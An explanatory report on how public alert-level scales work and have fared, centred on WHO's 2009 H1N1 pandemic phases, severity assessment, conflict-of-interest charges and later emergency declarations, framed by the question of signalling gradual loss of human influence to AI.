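# Public alert levels for slow-moving global risks: how they fared, and whether they could signal human loss of influence to AI

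## What is an alert level, and what would count as success?

An alert level is one step on an ordered scale of how serious an authority judges a danger to be. Governments, international bodies and groups of scientists publish such scales for volcanoes, storms, epidemics, terrorist attacks and nuclear war. The steps may be colours, numbered phases or, in one famous case, times on a clock face. Many of these dangers arrive within hours or days, but agencies also grade dangers that build over months or decades, such as drought and climate change. Alert levels might one day also warn of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them.

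An alert level is only one part of an early warning system. UNDRR's *Early warning system*, a glossary entry from the UN's disaster-reduction office, lists the parts as knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, official warnings, and preparations for acting on them. A well-made scale can still fail if nobody monitors the hazard or plans what to do when the level rises.

### The parts of a scale

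On 15 December 1989, during an eruption of Mount Redoubt in Alaska, a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines. It fell 4 km before the engines restarted, about 1 km above the nearby peaks. As Fearnley and Beaven recount in *Volcano alert level systems* (2018), the scientist in charge of the Alaska Volcano Observatory then presented a simple four-colour code for airlines at a staff meeting of perhaps thirty people. The code grew into a six-by-six matrix to satisfy the geologists, seismologists, mudflow specialists and ash specialists there. After the meeting, its designers went back to the four colours. The observatory began using the code in February 1990, and the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted it in 2005.

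The four colours are the levels. Indicators are the measured quantities that help to decide the level, which for a volcano include earthquakes, ground movement and gas. A trigger is either a condition that moves the scale from one level to another or an action that a level sets off automatically. The declaring body has the authority to change the level. The audience here is pilots and airlines, who did not need thirty-six cells. People may also attach actions to each level.

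Some triggers are much more exact than others. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, give the example of a marine service that warns of strong winds above 25 knots, gales above 34 and storms above 48. Volcano scales are mostly vaguer. Papale (2017), in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, criticizes definitions that use words like "elevated", "unstable" and "imminent", which leave the scientists on duty to decide what counts. Who sets the level also varies. In the United States it is scientists at the observatories, while in Italy it is the civil protection department, usually on the advice of a commission of scientists.

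The actions attached to alert levels cause the most argument. Volcano levels in the United States and New Zealand describe what the volcano is doing and give no advice. On Montserrat, a zone's level determines who may enter it. Japan's levels outline the expected activity and also specify the danger areas and the extent of evacuation. British counter-terrorism officials use separate scales for the threat and the response. According to ProtectUK's *Threat Levels*, five threat levels give the likelihood of an attack, from "low" to "critical", and three response levels cover protective security at particular sites. "Low" and "moderate" threats correspond to a normal response, "substantial" and "severe" to a heightened one, and "critical" to an exceptional one, though the response also depends on each site's vulnerability.

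Papale doubts that anyone can keep description and prescription apart. He argues that a volcano changes continuously, so dividing its state into four or five levels has no scientific value. The levels matter only because people act on them, so a scientist who raises the level has made a decision for society, whatever the official wording. Fearnley's interviews at the five US volcano observatories support his account of what happens in practice, since scientists there did weigh social consequences before changing a level. But Fearnley and Beaven think such weighing is unavoidable and want more dialogue between scientists and officials, while Papale wants scientists to provide probabilities and leave the levels to officials. Under either approach, a purely descriptive scale becomes prescriptive once a school or an airline writes it into its plans.

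### Levels have an order but no fixed spacing

Level 4 is worse than level 3, but not necessarily by as much as level 3 is worse than level 2. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) called such scales ordinal. Relabelling the steps 1, 2, 3, 4 as 1, 2, 10, 70 loses no information, because the numbers only show order. The same case stays in the middle of a ranked list, so the median still identifies it, but averages and differences change. Stevens didn't want to ban averages, which are often useful in practice, but he warned that they mislead to the extent that the steps are unequal.

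The steps between hurricane categories are very unequal. NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, publishes figures for each category's potential damage relative to category 1, based on storms that struck the United States between 1925 and 1995. The figures for categories 1 to 5 are 1, 10, 50, 250 and 500, though the last is based on only two storms. Averaging category numbers is therefore misleading. Two category 3 hurricanes have the same average category as a category 2 and a category 4, but the first pair comes to 100 units of potential damage and the second to 260. Differences between category numbers are also misleading, because the step from 1 to 2 adds 9 units and the step from 3 to 4 adds 200.

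Damage records from past hurricanes make it possible to work out how much worse each category is than the one below it. There is no comparable record for a terrorism threat that moves from "severe" to "critical". Without such a record, a statement that a danger has "risen two levels" since last year means only that it has risen.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for when a warning is worth acting on. Suppose protection costs *C*, and going unprotected means losing *L* if the harm occurs. If the probability of harm is *p*, doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when *C* is less than that, or in other words when

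*p* > *C* / *L*.

Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

Two users of the same flood warning can be right to respond differently. A hospital can save £100,000 of equipment by spending £5,000 on barriers, a ratio of 5%. A factory can save £100,000 of stock only if it closes and moves the stock, which costs £40,000, a ratio of 40%. If forecasters put the chance of a flood at 20%, each faces an average loss of £20,000 by doing nothing, so the hospital should buy the barriers and the factory should stay open.

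No single public alert can serve both. If officials raise it at 5%, the factory keeps closing when it shouldn't. If they wait for 40%, the hospital stands unprotected through risks up to eight times as high as it ought to accept. A threshold in between is wrong for the hospital over part of the range and wrong for the factory over the rest. Taggart and his co-authors, who work at Australia's weather bureau, concede the point: with a mixed audience nobody can maximise the benefit to every user, and the choice of threshold has to draw on consultation and on research into how people take false alarms and misses. (A false alarm is a raised level with no serious harm following; a miss is serious harm with no raised level before it.)

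More levels help a little. Officials could raise a yellow alert at 5% and a red one at 40%, and the hospital could act on yellow and the factory on red, if each knew its own ratio and officials published the percentages. But many scales grade an event's severity rather than its likelihood. For those, Taggart and colleagues recommend fixing one probability threshold and issuing the highest level whose chance exceeds it. If the threshold is 25%, and there is a 30% chance of more than 50 mm of rain and a 10% chance of more than 100 mm, the forecaster warns of heavy rain but not of very heavy rain. A 25% threshold implies that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

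In principle, the rule extends to much graver decisions. Papale reports that Marzocchi and Woo applied it to evacuations, which they consider justified once the probability of an eruption exceeds the cost of moving people divided by the losses from leaving them there. Calculating those losses requires putting a monetary value on people's lives.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

The rule uses the probability of the event, which is much lower after an alarm than people tend to expect. Suppose a flood has a 2% chance of happening in any given week, and a warning system detects 90% of floods but raises a false alarm in 10% of the weeks without one. Over 1,000 weeks there will be, on average, 20 floods, and the system will catch 18 of them. It will also sound in 98 of the 980 weeks without a flood. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, will be true.

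The system isn't useless. An alarm lifts the chance of a flood from 2% to about 16%, and silence lowers it to about 0.2%. Whether that is worth having depends, again, on the user. For the hospital and the factory, the 1,000 weeks cost:

| Policy | Hospital (ratio 5%) | Factory (ratio 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | £2.0 million | £2.0 million |
| Protect at every alarm | £0.78 million | £4.84 million |
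| Always protect | £5.0 million | £40 million |

The hospital cuts its costs by more than half, but the factory would do better without the siren. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives the general condition for a warning to beat doing nothing. On these figures, the factory would gain only if the false-positive rate fell from 10% to below about 2.8%.

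The condition gets stricter as events get rarer. Stephenson shows that for the rarest events, warnings lower the average loss only if the forecaster issues them much less often than the event occurs, which means missing most events. That seems ill-suited to a catastrophe alarm, and he suggests that people who fear catastrophe want to avoid the ruinous outcome rather than minimise their average loss. In his worked example, with a 1-in-30 event and a cost-loss ratio of 10%, the best false-alarm rate is 8% for a user who cares about average losses and 23% for one who cares about extreme losses.

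By contrast, Roulston and Smith (2004) give a reason to set the threshold higher. If false alarms make people less likely to comply with the next warning, the best threshold can be above the cost-loss ratio, because each unnecessary warning makes later ones less effective. How far to raise or lower the threshold depends on how quickly people stop listening, which has to be measured through experiments and field studies.

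### What makes slow-moving risks harder

This assumes that somebody knows the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Weather services know them roughly, because similar weather recurs often. Taggart and colleagues compared two rainfall forecasts for New South Wales across 78,713 cases over two years. Very heavy rain, the top category, fell in 114 of them. The forecast edited by meteorologists put 219 cases in that category and was right in 65; the automated one put 48 there and was right in 27. When misses were weighted three times as heavily as false alarms, the two scored about the same. Repetition also helped scientists develop volcano alert scales. Mount St. Helens erupted in cycles between 1980 and 1986, and scientists accurately warned of 19 of 21 explosions, some of them three weeks ahead. According to Fearnley and Beaven, that success prompted the observatory to develop an alert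 scale.

Slow risks don't provide feedback like this. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and, in the 1997 round, changes to national borders. The longest forecasts they could score ran for 25 years, so they couldn't finish until 2022. The specialists had done better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, though the samples were small. The result is somewhat encouraging for expert judgement, but feedback once every 25 years is too infrequent for tuning a threshold.

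There is also no obvious moment to raise the level. The UN terminology that Dominica's Office of Disaster Management reproduces in *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* defines a slow-onset disaster as one that emerges gradually, such as drought, sea-level rise or epidemic disease. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe "creeping crises", which have no clear beginning or end and become visible through smaller precursor events while public attention comes and goes. They add that when authorities deal well with one symptom, attention can drop and the underlying threat can go on growing. Some slow dangers never become an event. They are standing conditions, continuing harms or changes spread over a large population, with no single incident to point to, so "alert" is a slightly strange word for them.

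Slow risks can also sit at one level for years while the cumulative risk grows. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, an independent 1% chance of nuclear war each year adds up to a 63.4% chance over a century, and people tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. A scale of annual risk would show the same level throughout, so a level means little unless its publisher states the period it covers. A scale can also stay at one level because of saturation, which means it is at or near its top and cannot show further worsening. A declaring body that starts high to get attention leaves little or no room to raise the level later.

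### Five tests of success

Neither hits nor false alarms can measure success alone, because a forecaster can catch every event by always warning and avoid every false alarm by never warning. Targets that combine the two can also give forecasters bad incentives. Australia's weather bureau aims each year to detect at least 70% of dangerous fire weather while keeping false alarms to at most 40% of its warnings. Taggart and colleagues point out that late in the year, a forecaster well above the detection target but over the false-alarm limit would best meet the targets by warning only when the danger was almost certain.

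Five broader tests suit fast and slow dangers alike, and a scale can pass some and fail others.

One test of an alert level is whether it tracked the danger. Anyone can check this if the danger is measured independently of the scale, for example by deaths or rainfall. Without such a measurement, an outsider can check only whether the declaring body gave reasons and applied them consistently. Prevention makes the test harder to interpret, because a warning that leads people to stop an epidemic early will look afterwards like a false alarm.

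One test of success is whether the level moved both up and down. Officials can defend raising a level more easily than lowering it, because they take the blame if harm follows a reduction. But if they only raise it, it eventually reaches the top of the scale and can't be used to signal greater risk. People also learn nothing new from a level that never changes.

One test of an alert level is whether people understand it. They need to know the current level and what it refers to: the likelihood of harm, its severity, its spread, or the rules now in force. These are easy to confuse when one colour stands for several of them.

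One test of an alert level is whether it changed what people did. FEMA's *Factors That Affect Response*, a training page from the US emergency agency, counts a warning as successful when people take it seriously and respond in a timely and effective way, which requires more than understanding it. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) treats the delay between receiving a warning and acting on it as a research problem in its own right. For a slow-moving danger, ministries or companies may need to act more than households do, and it is often hard to show that they acted because of the alert level rather than the news that led to its change.

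One test of success is whether the alert level kept its credibility. Accuracy is part of this, but Fearnley and Beaven, following earlier work on science advice, argue that people use expert information when they find it scientifically credible, relevant to their needs and legitimate, meaning that it came from an open process that took account of their interests. On that view, people may stop heeding a body's alerts even when it is right about the danger, if they come to believe that it changed the level for some other reason.

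## What went wrong with the WHO pandemic phases in 2009?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, published its first plan for an influenza pandemic in 1999, two years after the first known human cases of the bird flu virus H5N1. It revised the plan in 2005 and again in 2009, each time dividing the approach of a pandemic into numbered phases. The 2009 version went online on 25 April, the same day WHO declared an international emergency over the "swine flu" H1N1, a different virus from H5N1. In under seven weeks, WHO raised its alert to the top level of the new scale. Most people who caught H1N1 recovered without treatment, and by early 2010 critics were accusing WHO of declaring a "fake" pandemic to enrich vaccine makers.

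The fullest account is the report of a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, which appears in the World Health Assembly's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). The report calls for some caution because WHO's Director-General proposed the review. But the committee took evidence in public, had free access to WHO's internal documents, and questioned critics such as the editor of the *BMJ*, the British medical journal.

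### Six phases and three sets of actions

| Phase | What had to be happening | What affected countries should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flu virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people | Write and rehearse plans |
| 2 | An animal flu virus has infected people | Write and rehearse plans |
| 3 | An animal or part-animal virus causes scattered cases or small clusters, but spreads too poorly between people to sustain outbreaks in a community | Write and rehearse plans |
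| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain community outbreaks | Try to contain it rapidly |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | Carry out the national pandemic plan |
| 6 | The same in at least one more country, in another WHO region | Carry out the national pandemic plan |

Up to phase 4, the level depended on how well the virus passed between people. Above that, it depended only on how far the virus had spread. Three countries in two of WHO's six regions were enough for phase 6. None of the upper phases depended on how ill the virus made people, so a new virus that caused only mild illness could reach the top of the scale. By contrast, H5N1 killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but fitted the description of phase 3 because it rarely passed from one person to another.

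The six levels had only three sets of actions between them, which is another problem visible in the right-hand column. The move from phase 5 to phase 6 changed nothing in WHO's advice to countries. Fineberg's committee called the structure needlessly complex and suggested that three phases might be enough: baseline, alert and pandemic. It thought the existing phases were somewhat useful for planning but much less so for running a response.

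### From the first alarm to the declared end

Mexican health authorities noticed small outbreaks of flu-like illness in February and March 2009 and at first took them for the end of the normal flu season. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States confirmed that Mexican patients and two children in California had the same new virus. By 24 April, Mexico had counted nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths.

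Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty in force since 2007, only WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and only after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, convened the committee on 25 April and declared the first PHEIC that day, but the committee wanted more information before leaving phase 3. Two days later, with cases confirmed in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom, Chan moved to phase 4. This was the only phase with a distinctive action attached, rapid containment, but WHO announced at the same time that the virus had already spread too widely to contain.

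Chan moved to phase 5 on 29 April after consulting only the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur, who agreed that the world had technically already reached it. Fineberg's committee later criticised her for leaving out the other members at such an important point.

The level changed twice in three days, then did not change for six weeks. John Mackenzie, the Emergency Committee's chair, told the reviewers that at the World Health Assembly in May several countries had "made quite an impassioned plea" against moving to phase 6 until there was good evidence of sustained transmission elsewhere. He and his colleagues also wanted to be certain, because the move had "a number of ramifications". By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. On 11 June the committee unanimously advised phase 6, and Chan declared a pandemic that evening.

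WHO then stayed at phase 6, the top of the scale, for fourteen months. The 2009 guidance included a "post-peak period" for when flu activity had fallen in most countries with good surveillance. By the start of June 2010 the most intense activity had probably passed in many parts of the world, but the Emergency Committee thought it too early to relax, and WHO did not lower the phase. On 10 August 2010 Chan ended the pandemic phase and the PHEIC together. Counting countries had helped WHO decide when to raise the phase, but it was not much help in deciding when to lower it, because pandemic viruses usually turn into seasonal ones, at different speeds in different places. Fineberg's committee concluded that recognising the end was a matter of judgement.

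A single global level also suited few countries. According to the report to the World Health Assembly, countries that H1N1 reached early thought the phase changes came too late, and countries it reached later thought they came too soon. Britain had activated its own plan by 27 April, two days before phase 5. Other governments acted when the phase changed even though they had no cases. This is the same problem as with the hospital and the factory, but with nearly two hundred users instead of two. WHO had intended the phases mainly for planning, but 68% of the 119 national plans it reviewed followed them, and only about half of countries had chosen their own triggers.

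### The missing severity scale

WHO had considered a severity scale before the pandemic. In April 2008, its advisers discussed a five-point US index based on the case fatality rate (the share of people with the disease who die of it), which ran from below 0.1% to above 2%. WHO decided that no fixed index could work across countries with such different health services. In May, experts worried that a scale of 1 to 10 would suggest more precision than anyone could achieve. WHO settled on a three-step verbal scale from mild to severe, based on both data and expert opinion, but did not define the terms.

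In practice, even a rough assessment of severity was hard to make. An internal WHO review on 28 April 2009 concluded that there was too little data to judge severity globally. Hospital admissions, an obvious indicator, reflected policy as much as disease. Mexico and some other countries at first admitted every case to slow the spread, some countries admitted every pregnant woman with the virus, and countries with few beds reported low admission rates. According to *Revision of clinical case definitions*, there was no global standard before 2009 for what counted as a severe acute respiratory infection, so national figures were hard to compare.

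The most frightening numbers came from Mexican hospitals, where an observational study followed 899 patients admitted between late March and 1 June 2009. Of these, 58 (6.5%) became critically ill, and 41% of the 58 died, or about 24 people. The patients were disproportionately young, whereas ordinary flu kills mainly the old. Fineberg's committee called the statistics alarming. But the 41% applies only to the critically ill. The study didn't include people who recovered at home, and in the spring of 2009 nobody knew how many of them there were.

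On 11 May WHO posted an assessment that, outside Mexico, the virus tended to cause "very mild illness in otherwise healthy people". At regional teleconferences on 1 June, however, some participants objected to using "mild" in a severity scale, and they discussed the alternative "moderate, aggravated, severe", which had no low step. When Chan declared phase 6, she described the pandemic as "moderate". WHO's reasons were that most people recovered without medical care, levels of severe illness looked similar to those of a normal flu season, and most health systems were coping. Those reasons would have justified "mild" at least as well.

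Two days earlier Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official who led the response, had tried to prepare journalists. He admitted that people would expect a higher phase to mean greater concern, and explained that it meant only wider spread. He was right on both points. WHO then told the public that the world was at phase 6 of 6 and that the situation was moderate, and left people to work out that the phase measured spread while "moderate" described severity. WHO added to the confusion by using "mild" and "moderate" both for one patient's illness and for the pandemic as a whole.

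Fineberg's committee thought one of WHO's main shortcomings was its lack of a consistent, measurable and understandable account of severity. It wanted WHO to report severity alongside spread, without making it part of the definition of a pandemic. The reports would use several indicators, such as hospitalisation rates, deaths and pressure on health services, and state how uncertain the assessment was. The committee also recommended using the same measures in every ordinary flu epidemic. Pandemics, at four in a century, are too rare to give forecasters the regular feedback that weather services get from rain, but ordinary epidemics would provide it.

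### Did WHO change the definition of a pandemic?

On the morning of 4 May 2009, a page on WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as a new virus causing worldwide epidemics "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Later that day WHO removed the reference to expected severity without noting the change. The next day it added that pandemics could be mild or severe. Critics who found the change concluded that WHO had loosened the definition so that H1N1 would qualify as a pandemic.

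WHO said that the old sentence described what an H5N1 pandemic might be like, and that a web manager had corrected it during a routine check. Chan gave a broader defence in a June 2010 letter to the *BMJ*, which Mara (2010) reprinted in full in *WHO’s Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*. She wrote that WHO had finalised its new phase definitions in February 2009, after two years of consultation, when H1N1 was not yet on the horizon. The dates support her, since WHO had released a draft of the guidance for public comment in October 2008, receiving more than 600 responses.

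But the guidance itself had also changed, and that change went back further than the web page. The 1999 plan said that WHO would declare a pandemic when a new virus was spreading between countries and serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. Notes in the 2005 plan listed severity among the factors that might distinguish phases 3, 4 and 5. As Mara observed, those notes were dropped in 2009. Fineberg's committee found that only the 2009 version clearly separated whether a pandemic was happening from how severe it was, and attributed this to a long effort to make the guidance more precise.

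Peter Doshi, a researcher who examined the dispute in WHO's own journal in 2011, thought each side was partly right. *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, from the European Union's disease-control agency (ECDC), summarises his argument that WHO's web page described what a pandemic would probably be like, but readers took this for a definition, which determines which events count as pandemics. Doshi also pointed out that none of the three plans formally defined a pandemic and that they contained only criteria for the phases. This is partly why WHO could truthfully say it had not changed its definition.

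The confusion was understandable, though, because the sentence on the web page began "An influenza pandemic occurs when", as a definition would. The alarming language also reflected the years WHO had spent urging governments to prepare for something like H5N1. ECDC cites Thomas Abraham's term "risk advocacy" for this habit of perhaps overstating a danger to get people to act.

H1N1 would very probably have qualified for phase 6 under the 2005 plan too, which weakens the accusation that WHO lowered the bar, whatever anyone's motives were. That plan required increased and sustained transmission in the general population, with no minimum severity. H1N1 also fitted the usual epidemiological definition of a pandemic, an epidemic that occurs worldwide or over a very wide area and usually affects many people. *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* points out that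 there is still no agreed mathematical definition. The usual one is loose, but it has never required a pandemic to be severe.

### Vaccine contracts and a secret committee

The definition of phase 6 mattered because declaring it could trigger large vaccine purchases. Before 2009, some governments had signed advance-purchase agreements with vaccine manufacturers that would take effect when WHO declared phase 6, even though WHO's guidance called for the same actions in phase 6 as in phase 5. The phase described the disease's geographic spread, and neither the phase nor the contracts took account of whether the disease was severe enough to need a vaccine.

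In July 2009 the press reported suspicions that WHO had declared phase 6 to benefit the manufacturers. In December the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, called for an investigation, and its parliamentary assembly held a hearing in January 2010. Critics alleged that WHO had exaggerated the danger, changed the definition to make H1N1 fit, and taken advice from people with ties to the drug industry. In June 2010 the Council and the *BMJ* both published findings that some of WHO's expert advisers had conflicts of interest.

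WHO had made the last charge hard to answer by keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's fifteen members secret until the pandemic was over. Chan said secrecy protected them from commercial and other pressure. Mackenzie agreed, recalling how companies and governments had pressed experts during the SARS outbreak of 2003. Of the eight members and one adviser who answered the reviewers' questions, five wanted WHO to disclose the names and four did not.

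The list WHO published on 10 August 2010 showed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone. That may have been right, but nobody outside could check it for nearly sixteen months. Fineberg's committee noted that WHO normally names its expert advisers only after they finish their work, which does no harm when the work takes a day. It concluded that in this case WHO should have named them from the start, and that WHO's procedures for handling conflicts of interest were not robust, systematic or open enough.

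"At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making," Chan wrote to the *BMJ*. She argued that the criteria for raising the level were hard to bend because they were virological and epidemiological. That argument is only half true, because Mackenzie's testimony shows that there was some flexibility in the timing. Governments lobbied against phase 6 and the committee held out for stronger evidence, but both of these delayed the declaration. An organisation trying to activate vaccine contracts would hardly have spent six weeks at phase 5 while cases appeared in dozens of countries.

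Fineberg's review committee reached the same conclusion in its report to the World Health Assembly. After interviewing WHO staff, advisers and industry representatives and reading internal documents, it said it had found no malfeasance and no evidence of actual or attempted commercial influence. As far as it could determine, no critic had produced direct evidence either. Some Emergency Committee members thought phase 6 had come too late, and none of those who replied thought it had come too early. They were judging their own advice, so their answers count for less than the dates. The lack of evidence doesn't prove there was no influence, but the timing makes the accusation implausible.

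The committee criticised WHO much more strongly for how it defended itself. WHO stopped its routine press conferences after declaring phase 6, when people most needed an explanation of what the phase meant. It took almost five months to respond to the charge that it had favoured industry. It was also slow to admit that its web page had been misleading and that its secrecy had invited suspicion, which made the false accusations harder to rebut. The phases did badly on credibility for reasons that had little to do with whether WHO had assessed the virus correctly.

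### Was phase 6 an overcall?

By August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths from H1N1 worldwide. Seasonal flu kills an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 people a year. Comparing the two figures makes the pandemic look misleadingly minor, because the seasonal figure estimates all flu deaths, while the H1N1 figure counts only people who died after a positive test. Many people who died of H1N1 were never tested.

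Later modelling for the United States gives some idea of the gap between confirmed and actual deaths. In August 2009 the President's scientific advisers published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. According to Fineberg's committee, the midpoint and top of that range turned out to be five times too high, which implies a modelled toll of about 12,000, or 18,000 at the upper end. The United States had less than 5% of the world's population, but its modelled toll of 12,000 was about two-thirds of the confirmed deaths worldwide. If people everywhere had died at the American rate, the world total would have been around 265,000, some fourteen times the confirmed count. This estimate is crude because death rates varied greatly between countries, but it shows that the confirmed count is weak evidence of how many people died.

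That toll would put H1N1 in the range of an ordinary flu season and well below the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which killed between one and four million people each. But 87% of those who died in the United States were under 65. The risk of death was seven times the usual seasonal risk for children and twelve times for working-age adults. A count of deaths alone understates this harm, because younger victims lose more years of life.

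Much of this was unknown in June 2009. WHO knew that the virus was new and spreading on several continents, that most patients recovered, and that some severe cases were in young, previously healthy people. It did not know the fatality rate or whether the virus would become more dangerous. Chan said publicly on 11 June that there had been few deaths and that she did not expect a sudden jump in severe cases. The Mexican hospital study covers patients up to 1 June, but it is better evidence of what doctors were seeing that spring than of which figures the Emergency Committee had ten days later.

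Governments had to decide on vaccine orders during the same months, because the first doses would not arrive until late September. They had planned for two doses per person, and learnt only afterwards that one was usually enough and that the virus had not mutated into a more lethal form. Chan attributed the mild outcome partly to "pure good luck". Some countries ended up with unused vaccine. Many poorer ones had little or none throughout, and the first donated doses became available only in late February 2010. By the cost-loss rule, ordering vaccine against a possible severe pandemic could have been right even though none came. Whether governments ordered too much depends on the probabilities they could reasonably have assigned in mid-2009, which the final death toll doesn't show.

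The declaration of phase 6 on 11 June was therefore accurate, not an overcall. Phase 6 meant that the virus was causing sustained outbreaks in more than one region, which was true and had probably been true for some time. The declaration was closer to an overcall in the sense that many people gave phase 6, which was also the sense on which the vaccine contracts were based. WHO arguably did overcall later, by staying at phase 6 into the summer of 2010 when its own guidance offered a lower step.

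## How did 2009 shape later WHO emergency declarations?

In June 2013 WHO replaced its six pandemic phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. Fineberg's committee had asked for a simpler scale, and governments were still unhappy about their unused vaccine. According to Medical Xpress' *WHO simplifies pandemic alert system after criticism* (2013), David Harper of WHO told reporters that the key change was making the system "very much risk-based", whereas the old one had looked mainly at spread. H5N1 bird flu moved from phase 3 to "alert".

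### Phases without triggers

WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017), which updates the 2013 text, defines four phases. The interpandemic phase is the time between pandemics, the alert phase begins when a new flu subtype infects people, the pandemic phase covers its global spread, and the transition phase covers the decline. The definitions don't require a set number of countries or regions to be affected. WHO moves between phases by judgement, using evidence about the virus, its spread and the illness it causes.

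Most national plans followed the global phases in 2009, but WHO later told governments to stop doing this. In a May 2013 Q&A, it described the new phases as an "average" of the situation in all countries (WHO, 2013). During the alert phase, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another was still preparing for one, so each should act on its own risk assessment. In effect, WHO gave up looking for a single threshold that would suit nearly two hundred countries.

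Some triggers remained. The Director-General can still declare an influenza pandemic, separately from the phases, and WHO acknowledged that such a declaration might bring contracts into effect. A future flu pandemic could therefore produce three global signals: a phase, a PHEIC and a declared pandemic. These serve different purposes, but people who struggled to reconcile "phase 6" with "moderate" may also find three signals confusing.

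WHO took longer to develop a measure of severity. The World Health Assembly asked in 2011 for one that could be used in every flu epidemic, and WHO launched the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA) in March 2017. WHO's *Frequently asked questions on PISA* lists four indicators: how easily the virus spreads, how seriously ill it makes people, how much illness and death it causes overall, and how much it strains health care. According to WHO's *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)*, countries use past seasons to set thresholds for each indicator and compare the current season with them. They can do this every winter, which gives them the regular practice that Fineberg's committee had wanted.

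### The yes-or-no alarm

None of this applied to Ebola, Zika or COVID-19, because they are not influenza. For those diseases, WHO's main alert was the PHEIC, which had no levels between declared and not declared.

The International Health Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, and it does not require that a declaration would do any good.

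If the Director-General thinks a PHEIC is occurring, he or she consults the government concerned. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Emergency Committee gives its view and the Director-General decides. The affected country can put its case to the committee, but it cannot postpone the meeting or veto the result. Before 2026, Directors-General always heard the committee first, although the text clearly requires its advice on *whether* there is an emergency only when the government disagrees. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which are not binding and lapse after three months unless WHO renews them.

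The delays below run from the first official sign of each emergency. These starting points are not strictly comparable, and two emergencies grew out of outbreaks with no clear beginning.

| Emergency | First official sign | PHEIC declared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 flu | Laboratories link cases in Mexico and California, 23 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 2 days |
| Polio | No clear start | 5 May 2014 | – |
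| Ebola, West Africa | Guinea reports an outbreak, 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | Brazil declares a national emergency, 11 November 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 82 days |
| Ebola, Congo | Congo declares an outbreak, 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | WHO learns of a cluster in Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Mpox | Britain reports a household cluster, 13 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 71 days |
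| Mpox, new strain | No clear start | 14 August 2024 | – |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | Both countries confirm outbreaks, 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days |

Chan declared a PHEIC for polio because the virus had begun crossing borders again and threatened the long campaign to eradicate it. Eleven years later the declaration was still in force, although the Regulations do not allow temporary recommendations to continue past the second World Health Assembly after a declaration. A signal designed for extraordinary events was now being used for a long-term condition, and few people outside public health still noticed it.

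Three months after the polio declaration, Chan declared an emergency for Ebola in West Africa. By then more than 900 people had died, and Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, had been warning since June that the epidemic was out of control. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. With Zika, Chan acted on much weaker evidence. Because Zika itself is usually mild, she declared the emergency over a cluster of birth defects and neurological disorders that doctors suspected the virus of causing.

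The longest delay came under her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus. The committee on Ebola in eastern Congo advised against a PHEIC in October 2018, in April 2019, and again in June 2019, even after infected travellers had carried the virus into Uganda. More than 1,600 people had died by July, when the committee changed its advice after a case reached Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border.

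For COVID-19 the delay was much shorter, but it attracted far more criticism. Jee (2020), who sat on the fifteen-member committee, describes its work in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree. Villarreal (2022) recounts that those present asked the Chinese authorities for more data instead of advising a declaration. The committee met again on 30 January and advised a PHEIC, which Tedros declared the same day.

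In July 2022 Tedros overrode a committee for the first time, declaring a PHEIC for mpox although nine members opposed it and six supported it. The disease had reached about 75 countries but had killed only five people in that outbreak, and opponents cited its low severity and the risk of stigma for gay and bisexual men. In August 2024 the committee had no such split over a new strain spreading from Congo to its neighbours, and Tedros declared a second mpox emergency on the day it met.

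### Did WHO fear another 2009?

The table seems to support the common explanation that WHO delayed because the backlash over swine flu had made it afraid to raise the alarm. Chan took two days to declare an emergency over H1N1 and four and a half months over West African Ebola. Procedure doesn't account for the difference, since the first Emergency Committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

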